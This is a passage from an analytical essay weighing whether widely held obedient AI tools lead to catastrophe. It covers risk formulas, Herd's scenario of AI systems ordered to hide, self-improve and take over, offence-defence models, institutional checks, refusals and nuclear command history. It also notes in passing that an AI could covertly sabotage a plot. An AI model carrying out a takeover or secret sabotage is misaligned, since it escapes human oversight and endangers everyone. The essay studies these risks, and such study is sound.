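The formula also assumes that the danger never declines. With a million controllers and s constant at 0.01, a catastrophe is certain to come eventually. If s starts at 0.01 but defenders learn enough to halve it every ten years, the expected number of successful attacks over all future time is only about 0.14, and the chance of never suffering one is about 87 per cent.

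Real controllers would also influence each other. Suppose that in any year either all million give the order or none do, and that each still has a one-in-a-million chance of giving it. The average is still one order a year, but in almost every year nobody gives the order, and the chance of surviving 50 years is above 99.99 per cent. So clustering alone makes a catastrophe less likely. Imitation is worse because it adds orders that nobody would otherwise have given. Bostrom expects the idea to attract more people once somebody has carried out such an attack.

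How we interpret the uncertainty about s matters even more. In the second case, each attack has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. But there may instead be a 1 per cent chance that a recipe for ruin exists at all, and if it does, it works every time. With about one attempt a year, the chance of surviving 50 years would then be about 99 per cent instead of 61, because there is probably no recipe to find. If there is one, civilization would probably end within a year or two. So a person who doubts that any recipe exists can accept that a million people have the tool and still expect to be safe.

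The value of s also depends on what counts as success. If a typical attack has a 1 per cent chance of killing a billion people but only a 0.01 per cent chance of killing everyone, the last two rows of the table describe the same world. Over 50 years, that world would face a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction. After a catastrophe, survivors might ban the tool or lose the means to run it, which would change all the numbers.

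The physician John Sotos had built nearly the same model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to explain why astronomers detect no other civilizations. He supposes that each of E people or groups can end civilization, and does so with probability P a year. The chance that civilization lasts y years is then (1 − P) to the power Ey, and its median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP) years. As a rough guide to how large E might become, he counted the people who had published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If a million holders each had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending civilization in a given year, the median lifetime would be about 700 years. Sotos doubts that human nature allows a chance so low.

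His model is more pessimistic than the formula above because it assumes that every attempt succeeds. If each of a million holders had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of trying, Sotos's civilization would typically last about eight months. If s were 0.01, it would last about 70 years. He models defence only as a reduction in E, and he doubts that it could keep E at zero. Each new pathogen might need its own remedy, which people would have to develop, manufacture and distribute before the disease took hold. His endpoint is milder than extinction, because he counts a civilization as ended when it stops sending signals into space.

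Sotos was generalising a 2013 model by Cooper, which does run to extinction. In it, ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing a disease that kills half of humanity on average, yet the species lasts about 8,000 years. Those inputs imply around a thousand releases in the first year, so nearly everyone would die almost at once. The species presumably survives so long because the diseases also kill would-be attackers, until so few people remain that attacks become rare. Widespread access to such a weapon could therefore destroy civilization long before it caused extinction.

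### When the first attacker wins

The formula treats p as a fixed trait of each person, but a controller who wants nobody dead might still attack because she fears what the others will do. Seth Herd describes this danger in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He expects the first human-level AI systems to follow orders, partly because the people in charge of them like power and partly because obedience looks easier to build in than good values. He also expects progress to be slow enough that no early system could painlessly prevent rivals from building their own. Such prevention, which AI researchers call a pivotal act, might require sabotage followed by constant monitoring and could set off a nuclear war, so the first controllers may decide against it.

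The systems then spread, and each can improve itself. Sooner or later somebody tells a system to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, make itself more intelligent, and take over. Herd calls this a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. Each player does better by attacking, no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. If the game is repeated, players can punish an attacker in the next round, but here the winner of the first round probably controls everything afterwards. Herd expects this to end in disaster, and considers extinction or a permanent dystopia possible if vicious people strike first while decent ones are still hoping for peace.

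This danger would grow faster with the number of controllers than the simple formula suggests. If each controller's chance of attacking is proportional to the number of rivals she fears, going from ten controllers to twenty multiplies the yearly risk by more than four.

A commenter replied that Herd's two main claims conflict. For the first attack to win, the attacker must be able to stop everyone else from building a rival, which would make the attack a pivotal act. A decent government that had this ability first could do the same and prevent the systems from spreading. If nobody can stop the spread, the first attacker can't keep its victory either.

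Herd granted that the same abilities serve both purposes. But he said decent people will keep putting off an act that could be bloody even if it succeeds. Someone with more selfish aims will find it much easier to order a robot army or provoke a nuclear exchange, so the worst actor tends to move first.

With this reply, the argument holds only under fairly narrow conditions. A first strike has to be easy enough for a ruthless controller to win, yet have bad enough consequences that every decent controller holds back until the technology has spread. After the discussion, Herd changed his forecast and now thinks the first group or groups would probably attempt a pivotal act before the most dangerous systems spread, even at considerable risk. That would prevent many people from controlling such systems, but it would also leave everyone else dependent on whoever acted.

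Herd also concedes that a handful of systems under a few governments could coexist for a time, as the nine nuclear powers have so far. He doesn't think this could last indefinitely unless the systems devise ways of cooperating that no human has thought of. He hopes the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, and share the benefits widely enough that other countries accept it.

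Herd's scenario leads less directly to extinction than Nielsen's, because a conqueror normally wants to survive and rule, while a cultist may want everyone dead. Herd says the first attacker would prefer a method that leaves the Earth and its people intact, and would use more violence only if subtler methods looked likely to fail. Everyone could still die if two attackers struck at about the same time, or if one started a nuclear war to hold back the others.

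### Whether defence catches up

Nielsen and Herd both assume that attack will often be easier than protection. The offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to do damage with a technology compared with preventing that damage, can change as both sides grow stronger. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts together.

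One of their models concerns flaws in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds some at random. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. If both sides find one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If both find five, the figure rises to 2.5. If both find eight, it falls to 1.6, and if both find all ten, the attacker has none. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

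They found the same pattern for an army that invades across a border. When both sides have few troops, the invader can mass its forces where the line is thin. With enough troops, the defender can fill the whole line, and an attack on a well-manned position usually fails. The pattern will appear wherever defenders can cover every point well enough to stop an attack there, and an attack has to succeed at some point to succeed at all. Missile defence probably doesn't qualify. Some interceptors always miss, so if both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. A ship also can't keep launching more interceptors at once without their getting in each other's way.

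This matters for obedient tools because software is easy to copy, so AI could multiply the efforts of both sides very quickly. In computer security, a world full of powerful tools might be safer than one with a few mediocre ones, if people installed the fixes. But Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work and deliberately set aside the advantage of striking first, so their models don't settle the two cases that worry Nielsen and Herd most.

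For pathogens, the risk depends heavily on whether defenders can protect against many diseases at once. If every disease needs its own vaccine, an attacker can always switch to another, as Persson and Savulescu argued. Sotos makes the same point with influenza A, which has about 880 million variants that differ from the original in just two letters of the genetic code, though he adds that only a small fraction of them would behave differently. Cleaning indoor air could protect against many airborne diseases at once, because germs can be removed without being identified. Nielsen notes that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, about $1,000 a square foot for each. This comparison suggests that a frightened and wealthy society could afford a great deal of protection.

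An attacker can also choose which field of technology to use. Herd quotes Eli Tyre, who reached similar conclusions and argues that somebody planning a takeover will look for a kind of weapon that favours the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that she can develop cheaply or quietly. Good defences in most fields therefore offer little protection if one field is undefended. For the same reason, the average offence-defence balance across technologies is a poor guide to the danger of extinction.

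It is much less clear how many such fields exist. The most convincing candidates for a recipe for ruin are all biological. Besides engineered viruses, Nielsen discusses mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, which some scientists fear would escape immune defences. He also discusses home-made nuclear bombs, but concedes that even if they were easy to build, they could threaten humanity's existence only by triggering a war between states. In Bostrom's account of easy nukes, too, no individual could devastate the world alone; it takes hundreds of people who each destroy a city.

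Living things are different because they make copies of themselves. Someone who releases a pathogen needs only a little of it, whereas blowing up a thousand cities takes a thousand bombs and a way to deliver them. Fire also spreads by itself, and Nielsen uses it as his example of a small cause with enormous effects. In 2014 the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection and lost another $55 billion to fire. But fire runs out of fuel, and the $55 billion in losses was well under 1 per cent of the American economy.

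Outside biology, the obvious way to get the same effect is to use machines that build more machines, such as the hidden factories in Herd's scenario. Nobody has built a machine that can reproduce itself from raw materials, and an attacker would need time and energy to let it grow while everyone else used their tools to look for it. Nielsen can't prove that other recipes exist. A friend of his thinks the whole hypothesis extremely unlikely, and Nielsen says that neither of them could prove his case because the question lies too far from existing evidence. Until somebody finds a plausible recipe of another kind, the danger that a lone murderer with an obedient tool could kill everyone depends mainly on biology and on how much the tool would add to the murderer's skill.

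### Whether faster progress adds to the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing down is often the wrong response when power is growing faster than protection. They give each level of technology a hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. In the formula above, the hazard rate is N × p × s. The total risk is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers the total risk if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, even though the next few years may look more dangerous. If the hazard rate never falls that far, a catastrophe is inevitable at any speed.

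Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people grow richer, an extra purchase adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. A sensible planner would then spend a growing share of income on safety, so the danger first rises with wealth and later declines. In an illustrative simulation, they set today's hazard at 0.1 per cent a year and find a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain where most people would expect a loss.

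The result depends on every relevant technology speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve only as time passes. If dangerous technology advances slowly enough, humanity may survive, but if it speeds up past a certain point, the chance of survival drops to zero. Nielsen describes a similar world, where AI speeds up research but protective measures still move at the pace of institutions.

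Their planner is also a poor model of a world with a million controllers. The planner weighs everyone's survival against consumption and can enforce the choice. A private owner who pays for safety bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Wealth can still make the public more willing to pay for protection, but some government has to collect the money and restrict the dangerous uses, which is difficult under Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition.

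A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum page about an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model, suggested that faster growth only draws the same balls from Bostrom's urn sooner, which leaves the total risk unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this can happen when the danger comes from the moment of discovery. Speed may even raise the risk if discoveries are more dangerous together than one at a time. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

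Some of the danger from many people having the tool arises when somebody's tool first finds a recipe for ruin. Most of it comes afterwards, because anyone who has the recipe could use it to attack until defenders find a defence. Halting research would therefore help most before the tool spreads. If research stopped after a million people had the recipe, they would all keep it, and nobody would be working on a defence.

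## The objection that people and tools correct each other

Shear's argument is easiest to believe if one imagines a single person with a settled wish and a tool that carries it out at once. Suppose a health minister tells a superhuman tool to end the threat of pandemics with a vaccine that spreads from person to person. The tool releases the vaccine by evening, and if it turns out ten years later to cause a fatal illness, nobody can recall it.

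Critics reply that people hardly ever use power that way. Parliament can cut the minister's budget, a regulator must license the vaccine, and her opponents are eager to catch her mistakes. A capable tool would warn her that the vaccine might mutate and suggest trying a weaker version on one island first. She would probably change the plan after seeing the results. She would need only enough wisdom to notice the next mistake, not enough to foresee the whole outcome.

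The objection comes from several writers, who attack different premises of the argument.

| Claim | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Controllers are institutions with procedures and rivals | An obedient tool removes the need for other people's cooperation |
| People revise their orders as results come in | Some controller's disastrous order will lead to a disaster that nobody can undo |
| Tools make their users wiser | The controller's wisdom does not keep pace with her power |
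| Intelligence is not power | A more capable tool gives its controller more power |
| Developers can train a tool to refuse | An obedient tool removes the need for cooperation, because the tool itself never withholds it |

### Controllers with colleagues and rivals

Krier thinks people discover their values as they go along. He said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that liberal democracy lets people with clashing ideas do this while living together. He expects something similar for AI.

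In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everybody has a personal AI agent to negotiate for them. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute without a regulator if bargaining were cheap and easy. In Krier's world, bargaining costs almost nothing. When a delivery truck approaches a street where a child has asthma, the truck's agent either pays the price that the family's agent has set for diesel fumes or takes another route. A billionaire who wants a public beach for a party has to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. Ten thousand residents can instantly form a coalition against a factory. Someone who controls one tool therefore has to bargain with many others who have tools of their own.

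Krier also puts limits on the bargaining. He compares them to Russian dolls, with the law outermost, then the rules of the company that provides the agent, and the user's wishes at the centre. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), Krier and four colleagues suggest that general ability might first appear in groups of less capable agents that work together. In that case, there would at first be no single machine for a mad king to seize. But Krier and his colleagues see this as a reason to develop new safeguards, because most safety research has concentrated on individual systems.

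Krier draws on Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Danzig argues that people have lived with artificial intelligences for centuries. A stock market reduces the world to prices and a government office to entries on a form, and both find patterns that no individual could. Nobody fully understands how they reach their results, yet societies keep them in check with auditors, inspectors and judges. Danzig suggests supervising AI systems like junior officials, who start on probation, undergo audits, and then either gain wider responsibilities or lose their jobs.

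This is a fair description of how most powerful organisations work now, and it makes Shear's example of one person controlling the AI look artificial. But Danzig gives two reasons why this arrangement may not last. Societies developed their controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries, and AI will leave them far less time "for reflection and reaction". And since people design bureaucracies to keep individual quirks out of decisions, he asks why a bureaucracy would employ humans at all once machines match them. Those quirks include the conscience of a clerk who refuses to stamp an order. The institutions that are supposed to check the tool therefore have a lasting reason to replace their own staff with it.

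Krier's proposal has the same weakness. He wants to automate audits, dispute settlement and the monitoring of public spending, and he expects the state itself to be gradually automated. If the auditor, regulator and judge who check a minister all run on systems that obey the government, she still has to follow procedures but no longer has any rivals. Krier concedes that a sovereign can always break its promises because nobody outside it can enforce them. He hopes public records will discourage it from doing so.

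He also concedes that bargaining, which can handle fumes, noise and ugly buildings, can do little about someone who intends to release a pathogen or use a recipe for ruin, since nobody could put a price on such a threat. He says that stopping a mad king or a lone murderer is still the state's job, though the same technology may help the state do it.

*AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* reproduces a post in which Krier adds that customer demand will shape AI systems, so he doubts scenarios where AIs act without regard to what people want. This is a good reply to the fear that AIs will disobey, but it is less reassuring when the danger comes from what someone wants an AI to do.

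Some people in the industry don't assume that existing institutions are enough. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball writes that a new team at OpenAI will study how to restructure free society so that people keep their rights and agency as AI transforms it. He opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back power. As long as people staff the institutions, though, a tool doesn't remove the need for their cooperation. How soon it could do so depends on how quickly they hand over their work.

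### Orders that people can take back

Many bad orders would do little harm if the person who gave them could foresee the consequences and stop in time. *What Success Might Look Like*, a post from the blog Working Through AI, imagines how this could work even with a superintelligence. Alice runs a company whose AI does research she can't follow. Her assistant Bob, a copy of that AI, spends the night building models and demonstrations that show her how the research will affect things she does understand, and which decisions are hers. Alice is like a customer who couldn't build a phone but notices when hers stops working.

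Other companies' AIs question Bob about his plans, and a human liaison officer gives him feedback. People can make the AIs stop doing something even when the AIs are convinced that people want it done.

An adviser like Bob would warn the minister about the danger of mutation before she approved anything. If neither of them could predict the danger, a trial might still reveal it. A trial replaces one irreversible step with several smaller ones that people can undo. Some orders can't be divided like this. A small test of a surprise attack would alert the rival, and a trial of a self-spreading vaccine can be undone only if the vaccine stays on the island. Any trial shorter than ten years would also miss an illness that takes ten years to appear.

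Revision also takes time, which a rival may not allow. The story of Alice and Bob explicitly assumes that people have solved the technical and political problems, that a global institution manages the risks, and that nobody is planning a war. Suppose instead that two hostile states have equally good tools, each able to plan an operation in an hour. A state that takes a week to review every plan gives the other a week's head start. If each side fears this, both will shorten their reviews, even if both would prefer longer ones.

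Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that if a human must approve every action an AI takes, in most cases either the human starts approving actions without really checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They argue more broadly in the essay that AI will change the world much as earlier technologies did.

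Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can usually stop such races by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulation worked less well for social media, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators acted slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. No regulator can stop states from competing with each other, so people are least likely to get the chance to revise an order in military use, where a mistake could do the most damage.

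A controller may also stop paying attention. In the story, if Alice and everyone like her stopped trying, the AIs would carry on well for a long time, but the system would eventually fail. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, quotes Anthony Aguirre's warning that increasingly autonomous AI will "more and more absorb power" instead of granting it as a tool does. This can happen without the AI disobeying anyone. A minister who approves every plan on her screen can still say no, but she no longer uses her judgement to correct the tool.

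### Advice that makes the controller wiser

Shear assumes that a tool supplies intelligence without the wisdom that usually comes with it. But an AI that gives good advice could supply some of both. The philosopher Will MacAskill argued this in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026. MacAskill works at Forethought, which researches how to get through the arrival of superintelligence safely. He thinks developers could train AIs to help people reflect on their values and consider how their choices affect others. He says people would often agree that a nudge from the AI was better for them if they had time to think about it.

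MacAskill expects advice from AI to matter a great deal. Millions of people already ask AI about politics and their personal lives, and he predicts that AIs will advise heads of state and that people will hand more decisions to AI as they come to trust it. If the advice is good, people might become wiser as they become more powerful.

But people can ignore advice, and those with the most power may be the least inclined to take it. MacAskill told Wiblin that people reflect well on their values partly because they have to deal with others, so someone with total power would probably reflect badly. Wiblin added that this already happens to people who become rich or rise within an organisation, because they stop getting the pushback that improves their ideas. Such a controller could also choose an adviser who agrees with her. On The Cognitive Revolution, Shear called today's chatbots a mirror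 with a bias and compared them to the pool in which Narcissus fell in love with his own reflection.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that people's goals are unsettled and that others can change them. He wants a definition that separates good counsel from manipulation, but can't find one that would help in building an AI. People tend to call an influence counsel if they like where it leads and manipulation if they don't. He notes that a self-help author will choose a title like *How to Win Friends and Influence People* and avoid the word "manipulate".

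He considers several ways to draw the line:

- **Forbid any change.** Developers could penalise an AI whenever a person ends up with different values from those she would have had if the AI had done nothing. But true information changes what people want, so this would discourage the AI even from telling her about the history of philosophy.
- **Compare with ideal reflection.** Influence could count as good if it moves her towards what she would conclude after unlimited thought. Byrnes finds this worth considering, but he has no idea how to train the kind of AI he studies to want it.
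- **Make the AI indifferent.** It could supply information without caring what she decides. But to explain something new and difficult, a teacher has to care whether the student understands it, and what people believe affects what they want.
- **Learn from human judgement.** The AI could copy people's sense of which conversations are good. But that sense can itself drift, perhaps because of the AI.

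Shear has a thought experiment that shows why a person's later approval of a choice doesn't show that the choice was right. In it, a pill would turn you into a vampire who tortures and kills people, and you would feel great about it afterwards. Nobody should take the pill, even though everyone who took it would be glad they did.

One commenter thinks a workable definition probably exists. An intelligent system solves big problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and it would make no progress if its parts kept overwriting each other's goals. So it must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. The commenter admits that this doesn't reveal what the definition is.

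Byrnes is mainly concerned with AI that has desires of its own and might slowly shift people's norms to suit them. An obedient tool has no such desires, but it could still change what people want. Suppose the minister orders her tool to make sure she is satisfied with its work. It could design a better vaccine or persuade her to accept a worse one, and either would fulfil the order. Even an honest adviser that improves her wishes has to change them, and someone must decide which changes are improvements. If the minister decides, the tool can't correct her worst blind spots, and if the developer decides, the developer's judgement partly replaces hers.

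So tools could well make a controller wiser if she is willing to accept correction, which would prevent many mistakes made in ignorance. They offer much less protection against a controller who wants flattery or who knowingly does harm.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to an earlier step in the argument. They think debates about AI mistakenly focus on intelligence instead of power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they deny that people have to let capable systems become powerful.

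Most of the proposed safeguards come from engineering and computer security. Auditors can test a system before anyone relies on it. Monitors can alert a human when the system behaves oddly, and circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a set threshold. The principle of least privilege gives each system access only to what its task requires. Designers can make actions reversible, so that people keep control without approving each one. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic systems handle the parts that need superhuman speed, and people control the rest.

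These measures work well for a hospital or a bank that worries about its own AI going wrong. They do less about the danger Shear has in mind, because the person who controls the AI may also set its limits. An employer can restrict what a company's AI does for an employee, but a head of state who controls the tool can grant it whatever access she likes. Least privilege limits what the AI can do, but it limits the controller's power only if someone else sets the permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a version of this problem when they allow that a sufficiently large company might bring down civilization before its carelessness drove it out of business, which is one reason they want power decentralised.

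They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a controller could not use her tool to outwit every rival government or persuade the public to submit. But the tool also couldn't reliably warn her about the political consequences of her orders. Two parts of the objection are therefore in tension, because forecasts good enough to save a controller from her mistakes would also give her an advantage over everyone else.

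*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their account of how people and AI will divide the work to the hardest case, superintelligent AI. They find that concept incoherent as people usually describe it. Since they wrote in 2025, the range of tasks on which AI outperforms experts has grown a good deal. Their distinction between capability and power still stands, but their doubt that AI could far surpass people who use it now looks less justified.

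In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the economy but not their view of the risks. They explained that the two views rest on different arguments. AI changes the economy slowly because companies must build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, but an attacker can skip those steps. Whether misuse leads to disaster depends on the balance between offence and defence, and on how well society has prepared.

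This concession is important because it means the murderer doesn't face the friction that slows the minister. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spread defences throughout society than try to keep AI out of the wrong hands, an approach they consider brittle because rivals can match the leading systems within months. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on defences in which, they say, governments have so far been reluctant to invest.

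### A tool that says no

MacAskill described to Wiblin a range of possible AIs. One extreme is like a hammer, which its owner can use to drive in a nail or crack a skull. The other is an AI with goals entirely its own, which might help people if they paid it. He thinks the interesting debate is about the AIs in between. AI systems already refuse to help design smallpox, and they may refuse or push back when someone asks how to hide an affair. MacAskill would also give them some concern for society, but he would not have them promote a particular moral view.

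Anthropic has applied the idea to the mad king. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it tells them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Its reason, which is close to Shear's, is that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the person is acting openly, and whether courts, elections or other checks still constrain them.

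Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, is also wary of relying on an AI's character. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he supports training guardrails into models but says a model's personality "is never a substitute for our democratic process". He argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints. He doesn't want a benevolent AI in charge any more than a benevolent dictator, and he thinks nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence.

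Barak's reasoning favours obedience wherever democratic institutions work, though he doesn't defend it outright. An AI that refuses to design smallpox is applying a rule that almost everyone accepts, but if it decides whether a government's emergency powers are legitimate, it is doing a court's job without having gone through any process that would give it that authority. If it judges wrongly, it might abandon an elected government during a real emergency. But a tool that always defers to institutions would be no use once somebody had captured them.

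So a great deal depends on who chooses the refusals. MacAskill says a handful of AI companies currently do, and Wiblin suggests it may be only a handful of people within them. A government could order a company to remove the refusals or train a model without them. MacAskill has explored how several democracies might jointly build superintelligence and write its constitution. He thinks this would be safer than a project run by the United States alone, though he doesn't present it as the ideal path. Each country would want to stop the AI from helping another member's leader become a dictator, and the countries are unlikely to all turn authoritarian. He admits there is a "huge tension", because such a project would itself concentrate power.

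Competition also works against refusals. Krier expects customers to switch providers when they find one too restrictive, and he considers this the main force that will make agents loyal to their users. Switching protects people from a company that imposes its own opinions, but it also lets someone with a terrible request try other providers until one accepts, unless the law requires all of them to refuse.

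An AI that refuses some requests can still be a tool, just as a car with a speed limiter is still a car. If it only declines a fixed list of requests, it need not have any goal of its own. It has two controllers, the developer and the user, and follows the developer's orders when the two conflict. Recognising a coup takes much more judgement than applying a fixed list, because a plotter can divide the work into orders that each look innocent. And an AI that went beyond refusing, for example by secretly sabotaging the plot, would be pursuing a goal that neither controller had given it.

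Having two controllers protects people from the user but not from the developer. To protect people from both, the system has to refuse the developer too, as Anthropic asks of Claude, and then it is no longer fully obedient to anyone. Refusal is therefore a strange objection to Shear's argument, because anyone who wants a superhuman AI to refuse its own makers already accepts that complete obedience would be too dangerous. They disagree with Shear mainly about whether the AI also needs to care.

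### How good the checks would have to be

Imperfect checks can greatly reduce irreversible harm, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose controllers give 1,000 consequential orders a year, of which 10 are bad. Colleagues, forecasts and refusals together stop 90 per cent of the bad orders, so one a year gets through. If people can reverse 90 per cent of the harms that follow, there is one irreversible harm a decade on average.

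| Illustrative case | Bad orders a year | Share stopped | Share of harms reversible | Irreversible harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Good advice halves the number of bad orders | 5 | 90% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Flattering advice halves the share stopped | 10 | 45% | 90% | 0.55 |
| Faster tools mean ten times as many orders | 100 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Nobody can reverse anything | 10 | 90% | 0% | 1 |
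| Flattering advice, and nobody can reverse anything | 10 | 45% | 0% | 5.5 |

Most irreversible harms would be more like a ruined river than the end of civilization, so the table overstates the danger if one reads it as a count of catastrophes. It does show that checks can fail in very different ways. Flattery makes the controller and her advisers miss more bad orders, raising the share that get through from 10 to 55 per cent. Speed increases the number of orders, so more bad ones get through even if every check works as well as before.

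Several checks can work far better than one if they fail independently. Suppose one order a year would cause irreversible harm, and the minister's tool, the regulator and the courts each miss one such order in ten, for unrelated reasons. Only one in a thousand then gets past all three, so the harm happens once every thousand years on average. If all three rely on the same AI model and make the same mistakes, they miss the same orders, and the harm happens once a decade. Automating every institution with the same system could therefore make such harms a hundred times more frequent, even if each institution did its job as well as before.

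The checks also can't stop a controller who has removed them. Suppose one of the ten bad orders each year comes from such a controller, while the checks still stop 90 per cent of the other nine. If people can reverse harms as often as before, that one order causes 0.1 irreversible harms a year on average, and the other nine together cause 0.09.

No realistic improvement brings any of these rates to zero, so the objection doesn't refute the premise that somebody will eventually order something disastrous. Nor does it refute the premise that some disasters are permanent, though trials and reversible designs mean that fewer orders can cause one. It does refute the idea that human folly plus a powerful tool leads directly to catastrophe. The danger could keep shrinking if independent checks improve faster than the tools multiply and speed up orders. But if people give up those checks to keep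 pace with a rival, Shear's lone controller becomes a much more accurate description of the world.

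## What history shows about people who hold destructive power

Nuclear weapons are the longest test so far of what happens when a few people can cause enormous destruction. Rulers, coups and one apocalyptic cult also give evidence about whether other people really restrain those who hold such power.

### One person with the bomb

After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, American forces planned to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August 1945. President Truman, who had known about the weapon for only a few months, told them to use no more without his explicit approval. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) traces today's American rule that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons to that instruction. The rule began as a restraint on the generals, but it doesn't limit the president's own power to order their use.

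A president considering a launch would normally confer first with the defence secretary and senior officers. A military aide who is always nearby carries a case, known as the football, that holds prepared attack plans and equipment for sending the order. The president reads codes from a small card to prove their identity, and the order then passes through the Pentagon to Strategic Command, whose crews launch the weapons. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a nearby submarine perhaps 15. *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) cites some analysts who estimate that a president who wanted to retaliate before the missiles landed would have less than ten minutes to decide.

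Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a president's order to launch nuclear weapons. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to change an order than stop it. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, said senior officers would respond to an illegal order by offering legal alternatives, but no president has tested this.

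Some presidents have worried the people around them. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* mentions Kennedy's strong pain medication, Nixon's heavy drinking before his resignation, and Trump's flippant threats. In Nixon's last weeks, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Schlesinger had no legal authority to do this, and it could have worked only because officers were still needed to launch nuclear weapons.

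The nuclear bomb is an imperfect stand-in for an obedient AI because, although one person has the legal power to use it, other people have to carry out almost every step. Kos and Gibbons write that a president "cannot accomplish this task alone".

Kos and Gibbons also studied how each president from Truman to Biden thought about his responsibility for nuclear weapons. Presidents were generally horrified when they saw the plans for total nuclear war. They made nuclear threats but tried to avoid carrying them out, and they consulted advisers without always following the advice. The responsibility seems to have sobered most of them, which is modest evidence against the premise that people never gain wisdom as fast as they gain power.

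Several presidents asked for options short of the all-out nuclear attack their staffs had planned, but entrenched interests and bureaucratic routine got in their way. So subordinates don't always restrain a reckless leader, and sometimes the leader is the one who wants restraint. A perfectly obedient planning staff would have produced the smaller options as soon as a president asked for them.

### Two officers and their legends

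On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known version, the Americans dropped practice depth charges to make the submarine surface, and its exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, took them for an attack and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. He needed the consent of two other officers to fire, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. This version comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board.

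The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that collects declassified documents, gives a different account, drawing on a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade. B-59 had already surfaced at night to charge its batteries when American planes flew low overhead, shining searchlights and firing their guns. Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

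Both incidents may have happened. Peace News, a British pacifist newspaper, compared the accounts using Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly* and found that three officers agreed Savitsky had also ordered the torpedo made ready while the submarine was still under water. But none of the crew members whose recollections support the tower story saw the exchange there. Arkhipov did, but he left out his own part in it when he described that night at a conference in 1997.

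Arkhipov was also hardly a subordinate, since as chief of staff of the four-submarine brigade he was, if anything, Savitsky's superior. In the Archive's version, he contributed information that a machine able to read a flashing light could also have given the captain. The case therefore supports Shear's argument no better than it supports the view that good tools correct their users. It would support Shear more if Savitsky had understood the signal and wanted to fire anyway.

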